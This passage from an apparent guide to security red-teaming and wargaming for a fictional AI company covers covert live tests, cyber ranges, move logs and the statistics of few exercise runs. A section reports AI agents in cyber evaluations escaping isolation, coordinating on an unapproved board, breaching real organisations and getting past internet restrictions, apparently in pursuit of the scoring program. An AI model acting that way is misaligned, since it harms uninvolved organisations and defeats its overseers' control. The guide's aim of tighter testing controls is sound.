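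Testing a supplier's systems requires a separate agreement with that supplier. The Bank of England's guide requires testers to have permission for the systems in scope, since otherwise they could break Britain's Computer Misuse Act. Larkfield can't give permission on behalf of the company that owns its cloud servers. The ECB recommends contracts that allow testing on a supplier's equipment, and Larkfield should negotiate those terms when it first signs with the supplier.

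The insider flag may prove the most useful. The Bank of England has found through CBEST that simulating insiders and attacks through suppliers lets a firm test controls inside its network, where defences may be weaker than at the perimeter. AI developers probably have the same weakness, because many of their researchers need broad access to do their jobs.

### Secret testing and help for testers who get stuck

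Once testing begins, the testers can change their approach if a route fails, as a real attacker would. They report to the control team at least once a week. They keep a log of everything they do, partly so that the control team can tell their work from a real intrusion. If an alarm sounds and the testers' log doesn't explain it, the control team should treat it as a real intrusion and suspend the test.

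Testers often get stuck because they have less time than a real attacker and must obey the law. The control team can then give them a leg-up, such as a password or a description of the internal network. The ECB doesn't allow leg-ups that hand over the flag or switch off security controls. The control team records each leg-up because it changes what the result means.

The white cell earlier estimated the attackers' chances of success as 0.6 for getting into the supplier's account, 0.5 for getting into the storage system and 0.4 for moving the file out, or 0.12 overall. If the testers spend five weeks failing to get into the account and the control team then gives them its password, the first figure becomes 1 and the overall chance rises to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the testers then succeed, the directors learn that Larkfield is weak against someone who already has a supplier's account, but also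 that this team couldn't get into one in five weeks. The final report should include both facts.

A single live attempt can establish facts that an estimate depended on, though Larkfield can't use it to determine whether the right figure was 0.12 or 0.2. In an earlier example, the Office's chance was 0.12 only because the white cell didn't know whether anyone watched transfers at night. If the testers discover that nobody does, the estimate rises to 0.4. If an analyst catches them at two in the morning, it falls to almost zero, at least for attempts during that analyst's shift.

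Defenders sometimes detect the testers so clearly that the test can no longer stay secret. The control team can then change the plan or pause until suspicion fades. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the EU rules allow the two sides to continue together for a limited period, which counts towards the twelve weeks. In one version, called "catch-and-release", the defenders detect the testers and then let them carry on. Larkfield should report the date of detection prominently even if the test continues, because it hoped to catch the intruder early.

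### Stop rules and limits on deceiving staff

The control team can halt the test at any time. The testers' tools should have "kill switches" that stop the tools from running outside the agreed systems or after the agreed date. The EU rules forbid testers to alter systems in an uncontrolled way or deliberately interrupt critical services. Testers also need permission to destroy equipment, attack systems outside the scope or disclose the results. After the test, they remove their tools, securely delete the passwords they collected and tell the firm which accounts they broke into.

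Larkfield needs some stop rules that a bank doesn't. A large training run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and an interruption could waste a lot of work, so the testers should stop if the run slows down or produces errors while they are nearby. They should also stop if they unexpectedly find that they can open the real weights. They can then note the time, take a picture of the file's name and call the control team.

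Testers need to deceive some employees, since real intruders do. TIBER-EU requires the plan to set ethical limits on this and explain how the testers will protect people's privacy. It also says contracts should ban blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. These limits rule out the Office's best route into Larkfield, which was through an engineer in debt.

Another way for Larkfield to test part of that route is to let the testers use a volunteer engineer's account without telling his colleagues or the night shift. This would show whether anyone notices an engineer opening files he doesn't need, but not whether someone in debt would accept the Office's money. Larkfield shouldn't try to find that out by offering real employees fake bribes.

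The control team should approve the wording of ordinary deceptions in advance. A false delivery notice or a caller who claims to have forgotten a badge is acceptable. An email about redundancies, a sick child or an employee's immigration status might fool more people, but it would do so by frightening them, and staff who feel humiliated may not report the next suspicious email. Nobody should lose pay or face discipline for being deceived, and the report to managers can use "a member of the storage team" instead of a name.

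### The replay

The testers deliver their report within four weeks of the end of testing. The defenders then write their own, matching the attack steps against what they detected and the records they kept. Within ten weeks, the two sides go through the whole attack together, step by step.

Suppose the testers report that they moved the stand-in file out on day 31 and nobody reacted. In the replay, an analyst explains that she saw an alert that night but closed it because a backup job sets off the same alert every Tuesday. If Larkfield had read only the testers' report, it might have bought a better detector, when it could solve the problem for less money by fixing the backup job.

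The ECB suggests that the two sides also discuss what the testers could have done with more time. They then hold a joint session on things they couldn't test in secret, which they might discuss or try on live systems. At Larkfield, the bribed engineer and sabotage of a real training run belong in this session. The ECB describes its tests as snapshots, and those of a fast-growing AI company can go out of date especially quickly, because the company may have moved its weights to a new data centre before it finishes the repairs.

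### Ranges

Some attacks are too destructive to test on live systems and too technical to work through in a discussion. Red teams can run these attacks on a cyber range, a copy of computer systems built for practice, where defenders operate real equipment that the red team is allowed to break.

The Irish Times (2026) reports that about 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 member states and five partner countries took part in NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, a seven-day live red-team exercise. Most connected from home to a cyber range belonging to Estonia's defence ministry, and about 200 people ran the exercise from Tallinn. A NATO red team played an unnamed enemy that tried to steal data from a classified network, shut down power grids and interfere with satellite communications. Planners also supplied alarming news headlines and false information.

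This time each country defended a digital version of itself instead of the imaginary ally of earlier years, with a storyline adapted to its own infrastructure. Ireland had more than 90 people in a Dublin barracks, including lawyers and 18 employees of the electricity company ESB. A map turned red wherever the hackers had crippled a virtual grid. One of the two Irish teams showed red on it for ten or fifteen minutes, and the other stayed green throughout.

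A senior member of the Irish team said it came out "in very good shape", which is fair for its performance on the range. But the defenders knew an attack was coming that week and had gathered a large group to meet it, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on a quiet Sunday with three people on duty. A live test measures that better because the defenders have no warning.

The planners also used no AI, citing security and ethical concerns. In the same week, a NATO official warned that AI could cut the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it to hours or even minutes. Teams that practise only against human hackers may therefore get used to having more time than they will have in a real attack.

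Larkfield could build a small range with a copy of its storage network and a toy model. A red team could then corrupt a training run or delete every backup, and the engineers could practise rebuilding. But the copy would probably be tidier than the original. It wouldn't include the sort of flaw testers find in the real network, such as a forgotten account that an engineer set up three years ago.

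### Promises, tests and results

Public information about how well AI developers test their security contains more promises than results. According to SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026), OpenAI named SpecterOps, a security company, as a partner for continuous adversarial red teaming in a March 2025 security update. In a separate announcement, SpecterOps (2026) claimed years of experience working with red teams and defenders at large organisations, "including OpenAI itself".

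These statements are good evidence that the two companies have worked together. An outsider can't learn from them which systems the testers attacked, how long they had, whether the defenders knew, or whether anyone reached the weights. SpecterOps also has a commercial reason to mention a famous client.

OpenAI's more recent *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "code red" in which more than 250 people examined over 100 service areas. It presents independent retesting of deployed fixes as part of the company's new approach. Retesting is valuable because fixes often fail. But a search for flaws by a company's own staff is a different exercise from a secret attack by outsiders, and the number of people involved doesn't show how secure the systems are.

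Anthropic's commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has revised several times. The October 2024 version said that Anthropic expected its security audits to include periodic independent testing by expert red-teamers. A complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026 weakened an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That pledge didn't concern security tests, but a company can withdraw any voluntary promise, so citations should give the policy version.

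AI developers face weaker legal requirements than those in DORA. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework covering how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary but more specific. It includes a commitment for developers of the most capable models to state which attackers they intend to withstand, and it lists red-teaming as one way to check their protections. None of the three requires a covert twelve-week test with a supervisor from outside the company.

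British regulators publish test results for banks as a group but not for individual banks, so every bank can learn from the findings without any one being embarrassed. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) pools lessons from recent tests, and American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that firms often failed to maintain "strong configuration practices".

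AI developers can't copy this exactly, because so few companies train the most capable models that readers might guess whose weakness a report described. But each developer could publish something like the certificate issued at the end of a TIBER-EU test, which gives the dates, the length of the active testing, the functions in scope, any the testers didn't reach, and whether the firm used its own staff as testers. Investors and governments would learn whether the company had run a serious test, while attackers would learn almost nothing useful. Larkfield could also add the number of leg-ups and whether someone had retested the repairs.

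### Bringing these rules into AI red teaming

AI companies' red teaming of their models has developed largely apart from cyber red teaming of this kind. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and argues that the two should merge. Its lead authors work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has long experience in computer security.

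The main argument for testing a model together with the software around it is that attackers will use whichever is easier to exploit. A team that tests only servers, for instance, will overlook an AI assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an email. Testing each part separately can also miss dangers that arise only when the parts are combined.

A review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about cyber red teaming found that none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers covered preliminary agreements with the host, scanning or vulnerability analysis. This is good evidence that the two groups of researchers write about different things, but weaker evidence about what testers do in practice. Companies seldom let testers publish what they did, and a team may well agree on terms with its host without mentioning it in a paper.

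Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt written rules of engagement that set the scope, the attacker to imitate, the permitted methods and the legal position before testing starts. The host must protect honest testers from legal action, say what it wants to learn and allow publication after a delay. The testers must stay within the agreed limits and report flaws responsibly. As an example of poor coordination, the paper describes a flaw that let outsiders extract training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

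Critics of this view say that AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software and need their own reporting centres and reward schemes. They fear that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The finance model is hard to apply to AI in one respect, because a bank's repair plan gives each problem a solution and a completion date, whereas many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues accept this and recommend layers of protection around the model, which engineers already use for the few flaws in ordinary computing that nobody can repair.

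Sinha and colleagues' case is convincing for attacks on a developer. Someone stealing weights from Larkfield might start by tricking an AI assistant and finish by copying files from a server, so the company needs one team that can follow the whole route. The case is weaker for harms that involve no intruder. If a model gives bad advice to a lonely teenager, an attacker's profile is little help, and Sinha and colleagues would bring in psychologists. Developers can test for such harms separately and still use the same rules on permission, reporting and repair.

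The paper also says that, when it was written, misaligned AI systems appeared to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. Within about a year, AI agents in artificial scenarios were gaining access to real companies' systems.

### When the tester is an AI agent

AI developers measure how dangerous their agents are by giving them hacking tasks, which are supposed to target practice systems. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the real servers of Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be working out how the evaluation's scoring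 program operated.

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). None of the organisations had agreed to take part in a test.

The limits on scope were the first to fail. A human tester who reaches a computer outside the agreed scope has good reasons to stop, including a contract, a career and the criminal law. An AI agent may be restrained only by a sentence in its instructions while being scored on whether it succeeds. The EU rules on out-of-scope systems depend on testers understanding the prohibition and fearing the consequences, so a company using agents has to enforce the scope with equipment that blocks connections to those systems.

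The companies also relied on isolation that didn't exist. A range is safe for destructive attacks only if nothing can leave it, and an agent that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find a gap that the range's designers overlooked. In the OpenAI case, the agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other but weren't, so an assessment of a single agent would have underestimated the danger.

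OpenAI's supervision came too late to help Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the dates in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and in Fortune's coverage. A bank's control team hears from its testers every week and can ask them about any alarm. During this attack, nobody at OpenAI could have told Hugging Face where it was coming from.

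Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. On 20 September, however, another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on internet access during a training run, which suggests that the company's first repairs were incomplete. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The leaders of both companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, but this has not happened yet.

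Larkfield may still want agents in its own live test, because they can try far more routes than three people can. It should run them on machines that can physically reach only the listed systems. A person should watch the agents and be able to cut the connection, and outsiders should have a telephone number they can call at any hour. Before the first run, an engineer should try to reach an outside website from one of those machines. If the page loads, the control team should cancel the run.

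## Recording moves and drawing conclusions

A live test leaves traces in the computers it touches, and the testers can explain most of them from their log, but the only record of a wargame or tabletop exercise is what people wrote down. If nobody notes why Larkfield's managers kept a supplier's account open, the managers will later give, probably sincerely, a reason that fits what happened next.

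### The move log

The white cell should log every round as it happens. Each entry should include each side's intent, what it knew at that moment, the options it rejected and its move, along with the ruling and the time. With intent and information recorded, later readers can judge a decision by what the players could have known, and the rejected options show how close the decision was.

The entry below covers the Office's attempt to steal the weights in the sixth round. The white cell rolls a number from 1 to 100 for each stage, and the stage succeeds if the roll is at or below its percentage chance of success.

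| | The Office | Larkfield's managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Month 11 of the story; move received at 2:10 p.m. on day two | Month 11; decision received at 2:05 p.m. |
| Intent | Get a complete copy before the director's deadline | Finish the cooling repairs before the end of the year |
| Information | The audit is over and the supplier works at night. Wrongly believes that all the weights are in one data centre. | The audit found nothing. The supplier is behind with the repairs. |
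| Options rejected | Wait for next year's model (the director would not accept it). Have the engineer move the file alone (he needs a colleague's approval). | Close the supplier's account at night (repairs would slip by a month). Have someone watch the supplier's work (nobody is free). |
| Move | Enter through the supplier's account, reach the storage system, move the whole file out | Let the supplier work at night for two more weeks |
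| Ruling, 2:25 p.m. | Chances 60, 50 and 40; rolls 34, 47 and 71. The last stage fails. The advisers thought that a transfer this large would probably set off an alarm. | None needed |
| Message, 2:35 p.m. | The transfer stopped partway and the copy is incomplete | An alarm reports an unfinished transfer through the supplier's account |

Most of the Office's column comes from its move sheet, and the managers can fill in a similar sheet. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends building data collection into play this way because it adds little work for the players. Teams rarely write down the options they rejected, though, so each room needs a notetaker who listens for them. The notetaker should finish the first five rows before anyone hears the ruling. This delays each round by a few minutes.

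Analysts at the US Army War College also record the audio of most games so they can check their notes, according to Markley's *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (2015). If a language model plays the Office, the log should include the model's exact version, the prompt, and the unedited reply. Any list of rejected options the model gives needs the same caution as its stated reasons.

### From notes to findings

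In RAND's Day After exercises, a dedicated notetaker records the discussion and looks for key issues (the judgements on which the players' decisions depended), capabilities (things they wished the government had) and playbooks (plans they wanted someone to write in advance). The notetaker also records needs that the discussion only implied. Analysts who watched the session then sort the notes into these three categories, a step that researchers call coding, and compare the runs. For the seven Societal Warfare games, RAND gave its notetakers a standard template, which makes it harder for one of them to skip a subject that the others covered.

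The four runs of Robot Insurgency produced seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. RAND often states how many groups raised a point, which helps readers weigh it. Secure communications came up in one run, messages to the public in two, and a private channel to Beijing in all four. But the groups didn't all get the same prompts. RAND asked only some of them to work backwards from the crisis to what might have prevented it, and worries about civil rights came up in two sessions that included this task. A count of two in four might therefore mean that both groups with a reason to discuss a subject raised it.

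The three categories also limit what the method can find. They mostly capture what players were unsure of or lacked, so a bad decision or a clever deception has no obvious place in the notes. Recording implied needs also requires interpretation, so Larkfield's notetakers should write what people said in one column and what they think it meant in another. That way, someone else can disagree with the interpretation.

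NATO's analysts start earlier, while the designers are still building the game. They write a data collection and analysis plan that breaks each objective into questions and names a source for each answer. If Larkfield's objective is to find out who would take the model offline, the questions might be who gave the order and how long it took, and the source would be the move log. The analysts test the plan in a rehearsal, so if the game doesn't produce the data, the organisers still have time to change the game or warn the people who asked for it. The plan usually includes a written survey at the end of the game, because some players say little in front of confident colleagues.

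After play, NATO's handbook suggests setting out each theme as an observation, a discussion, a conclusion and a recommendation. At Larkfield, the observation might be that the managers took fifty minutes to disconnect the servers after the alarm. The discussion would add that the operations director was ready to disconnect them at once but thought only the chief executive could give the order. The analysts might conclude that nobody knows who has the authority, and recommend that the directors name one person and a deputy. A reader who disagrees with the recommendation can trace it back to the step they dispute. This is harder with a list of capabilities, because the list doesn't show what went wrong without them.

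RAND's method suits its purpose of gathering ideas from many groups quickly. A company with one exercise a year and three specific questions would do better with NATO's plan.

### Measures from live tests

Live tests can produce numbers that a discussion can't. The three most useful are time to detection, time to containment and flags reached. The two times mean little until the control team has defined when each starts and stops.

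| Measure | Definition | Result in Larkfield's test |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the testers' first access until a defender recognises an intrusion and reports it | 35 days |
| Time to containment | From detection until the testers have lost all access | 2 days |
| Flags reached | Number of flags, with any leg-ups noted | 3 of 5, one of them after a leg-up |

In the earlier example, the stand-in file left on day 31 and an analyst closed the alert. Suppose the testers had got in on day 10, another analyst reported them on day 45, and they lost their last account on day 47. If Larkfield counted the closed alert as a detection, the time to detection would drop from 35 days to 21, although nobody had understood what was happening on day 31. The order of events also matters, because containment was quick, at two days, but the file had already been gone for a fortnight when the second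 analyst reported the testers.

Average detection time can be misleading when some attacks go undetected. Suppose defenders catch one attack after four days and another after ten, and miss a third for the whole 84 days of testing. The average for the two they caught is seven days, and it would still be seven if they had missed five more. Larkfield should record the third as "more than 84 days" and report the median of all three, which is ten days.

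These measures don't explain why anyone acted as they did, so the control team also needs the defenders' own account from the replay, recorded in much the same form as the move log.

### Whether two coders agree

RAND's Robot Insurgency report lists shutting down vulnerable systems as a key issue, a capability and a playbook. That is reasonable, since players discussed all three aspects, but it means two careful people could easily sort the same remark differently. RAND does not report how often its analysts agreed.

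Larkfield can measure this by having two people code the same passages separately. Suppose they each sort 60 passages from the managers' discussion.

| | Second coder: key issue | Second coder: capability | Second coder: playbook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: key issue | 20 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| First coder: capability | 4 | 14 | 4 | 22 |
| First coder: playbook | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 24 | 21 | 15 | 60 |

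They agree on the 44 passages along the diagonal, or 73 per cent. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, because two people who sorted at random would sometimes pick the same category. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the chance agreement, multiply the two coders' shares for each category and add the results:

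(24/60 × 24/60) + (22/60 × 21/60) + (14/60 × 15/60) ≈ 0.35

Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers use various, somewhat arbitrary thresholds for acceptable agreement, but 0.58 is too low to draw strong conclusions from small differences between runs.

The table also shows that eight of the sixteen disagreements are between capabilities and playbooks. The coders could write a clearer rule, such as counting something as a playbook only if players described steps in order, and then code a fresh set of passages. Or they could merge the two categories, which would raise kappa to about 0.72 but lose a distinction the directors may want.

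Kappa can be low for rare categories even when coders agree on most passages. Suppose two coders look for signs of deception in 50 passages. They both flag one passage, and each flags two more that the other doesn't. They agree on 92 per cent of the passages, yet kappa is only about 0.29, because nearly all the agreement is on passages that neither coder flagged. It is best to publish the full table of agreements and disagreements along with kappa.

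Two coders can also agree and both be wrong, particularly if they work from the same incomplete notes. A second notetaker in the room would record some of what the first one missed, but this would take up another person's day.

### What a few runs can support

Suppose all four runs of an exercise end with the managers failing to disconnect the servers in time. At the 95 per cent confidence level, this result is consistent with any failure rate above about 47 per cent, so it doesn't show that managers nearly always fail. If each run has the same probability *p* of ending in failure, and no run affects another, the chance of four failures in a row is *p*⁴. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5 per cent, which is the fourth root of 0.05, or about 0.47.

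| Runs, all ending alike | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Four identical results are therefore compatible with an outcome that happens slightly less than half the time. A single exception weakens the evidence a great deal, because if three of the four runs end in failure, the lower bound is only about 25 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to things that never happened. If no team in four runs thought of checking the backups, the true share of teams that would think of it could still be as high as 53 per cent.

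Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume independent runs drawn from the same population. RAND changed Robot Insurgency slightly between runs, so the results don't give a rate for any single scenario. Each run had different participants, but RAND found some of them through recommendations from invitees and its own experts, and people who recommend one another may think alike. Runs within a company are even less independent, because the same managers may play twice. If two teams each played twice and repeated their first decision, Larkfield would have four runs but only two independent results, and the lower bound would fall to 22 per cent.

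Having many players doesn't make the conclusions much stronger. Fifty people took part in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, but people in one room persuade each other, so their joint recommendation is a single result. Private votes before the discussion would give more independent answers.

Analysts who choose what to count after seeing the results can mistake luck for a pattern. If a simulation includes twenty unrelated yes-or-no decisions, each equally likely to go either way, any one of them has a one-in-eight chance of going the same way in all four runs. An analyst who searches the notes for unanimous decisions can therefore expect to find two or three by luck. Analysts can avoid this problem by writing down which outcomes they will count before the first run. They can still report surprises, labelled as ideas to test next time.

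Some conclusions need only one run of the exercise. If a team discovers that the emergency plan names a manager who left the company in March, three more runs would add nothing. Repetition matters when the directors want to know how often something would happen. Even then, NATO's handbook advises following wargames with other kinds of analysis. Gordon (2023) reports in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* that Becca Wasser, who runs wargames at the Center for a New American Security, recommends "always pairing game results with additional research". Larkfield could follow its exercise by checking who actually holds the passwords.

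### Assumptions that come back as findings

RAND's first key takeaway from Robot Insurgency was that players needed to know who was responsible. The players' reasons for wanting to know are a real finding. But every group's discussion of the culprit shows only that they answered the question, because the script withheld the culprit's identity and players were asked how to respond to that uncertainty.

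Designers can guard against this error by listing, before play, everything that the script or the rules make inevitable. Someone outside the design team then compares the draft report with the list and removes any finding that appears on both. At the Army War College, the project manager who planned the game usually writes the report as well, and people in that position will find it hard to notice their own assumptions. Writing the list takes an afternoon, and checking the report against it takes perhaps a day.

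Varying an assumption can show how much it affected the result, which merely listing it can't. But this takes more runs, because eight runs split between two versions provide only four of each.

### Hindsight

The log shows that when Larkfield's managers let the supplier work at night, the audit had found nothing, the repairs were late, and they had no specific reason to suspect the supplier. Those facts are a fairer basis for judging the decision than the managers' later discovery that the Office used the supplier's account, which makes it look careless. The decision would have been just as good or bad if the Office had never made the attempt, or if the third roll had been 30 instead of 71.

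RAND's retrospective question at the end of the second turn helps identify better options. But by then the players know who the attacker was, so their answers are poor evidence of what they should have done at the time.

Larkfield could show the managers' column of the log, stopping just before the ruling, to two experienced people who weren't at the exercise and ask whether they would have kept the account open. If both would have, the problem was probably the information that reached the managers, and replacing the managers wouldn't help. The organisers would have to keep the reviewers from hearing about the exercise until the reviewers had answered, which is difficult in a company of 900 people. Outside reviewers would be easier to isolate but would cost more and know less about the company.

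### Pressure from sponsors

The sponsor is the person or office that asks for an exercise and usually pays for it. Downes-Martin (2014) writes in *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor* that the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor often try to influence a game's design, even during play. He considers this inappropriate interference and expects the game director to manage all three until the report is finished.

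*Defense Analysis*, a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the pressure works. Staff who run games for their own organisation may want to avoid embarrassing it. Contractors have a financial reason to please the sponsor, who may hire them again. Officials at one military command suspected that an aerospace contractor was using a wargame to promote systems it was selling. These are officials' impressions, but the incentives are plausible. A company that sells intrusion detectors would therefore be a poor choice to run Larkfield's exercise.

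At Larkfield, the sponsor might be the head of security. A good result would protect his reputation, but a bad one might bring him a bigger budget, so nobody can assume which result he would prefer. The lead organiser should therefore report to the directors. GAO found similar arrangements at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, where wargaming staff told auditors they could resist pressure because they were outside their sponsors' chain of command.

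One drawback of independence is that outsiders often lack access to sensitive information. Officials told GAO that games designed without that information can lead participants to flawed conclusions. A head of security who doesn't control the exercise may also be slower to explain where the real weaknesses are.

Another remedy is to record every request to change the game or the report, along with who made it and what the organisers did. This takes minutes, though it can be awkward when the request comes from one's boss. The first draft of the report belongs in the same file. At the Army War College, a draft passes through three directors before it reaches the commandant, who authorises its release. Each reader may catch mistakes but could also soften an unwelcome finding.

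RAND paid for Robot Insurgency from its own income and from gifts. It names the donors, who include the investor Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both known for funding work on the dangers of AI, and says that they have no influence over its findings. Readers can't verify that claim, but they can take the names into account, and disclosure takes almost no effort.

### Secrecy

A full report on Larkfield's exercise would help a real thief, so the company has good reason to restrict it. But if outsiders can't see how the white cell reached its rulings, they have to take the conclusions on trust. American defence officials have had this problem for years. Most game results are classified, according to an account of the Joint Staff's wargaming programmes published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. In one exception, in April 2018, the head of US Transportation Command told Congress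 that a wargame had exposed critical weaknesses and changed how his command planned for losses and cyberattacks. His testimony is evidence that he took the game seriously, but nobody can judge from it whether the game was sound.

Poor record-sharing, as well as secrecy, makes it hard to learn from past exercises. The Defense Department set up a shared repository for wargame results in 2015, but GAO found that organisations didn't have to contribute, that some officials thought it had closed and that others had never heard of it. Several services kept their records in separate systems with no regular way of sharing them. GAO recommended common reporting standards, and its tracking page still listed that recommendation as open in December 2025. A company with several offices could lose track of its exercises in the same way.

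Promises of confidentiality can also lead organisers to destroy evidence. Markley writes that when players speak on a not-for-attribution basis, the Army War College destroys the audio recordings once it releases the report. This encourages frankness, but afterwards nobody can check the notes against what players said. Larkfield could instead keep a transcript without names for a year and let one outside reviewer read it. Some managers would speak less freely, and colleagues might still recognise them from what they said.

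Larkfield should write two reports, a restricted one containing the complete log and a public one. The public report would leave out the routes the Office tried and the defences that failed, but would state how many runs took place, what changed between them, how the white cell made its rulings, what the designers assumed and who paid. The Marine Corps plans something similar for its largest games, with unclassified versions within 90 days. Preparing the public version takes an experienced editor several weeks, and a patient reader may still infer something from what it omits.

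The company could also calculate a digital fingerprint of the complete log on the day the exercise ends and give the fingerprint to the outside reviewer. A fingerprint is a short code that a standard program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. If the reviewer runs the program on the log a year later and gets the same code, nobody has changed the log since. The code can't show whether the notetaker heard correctly.
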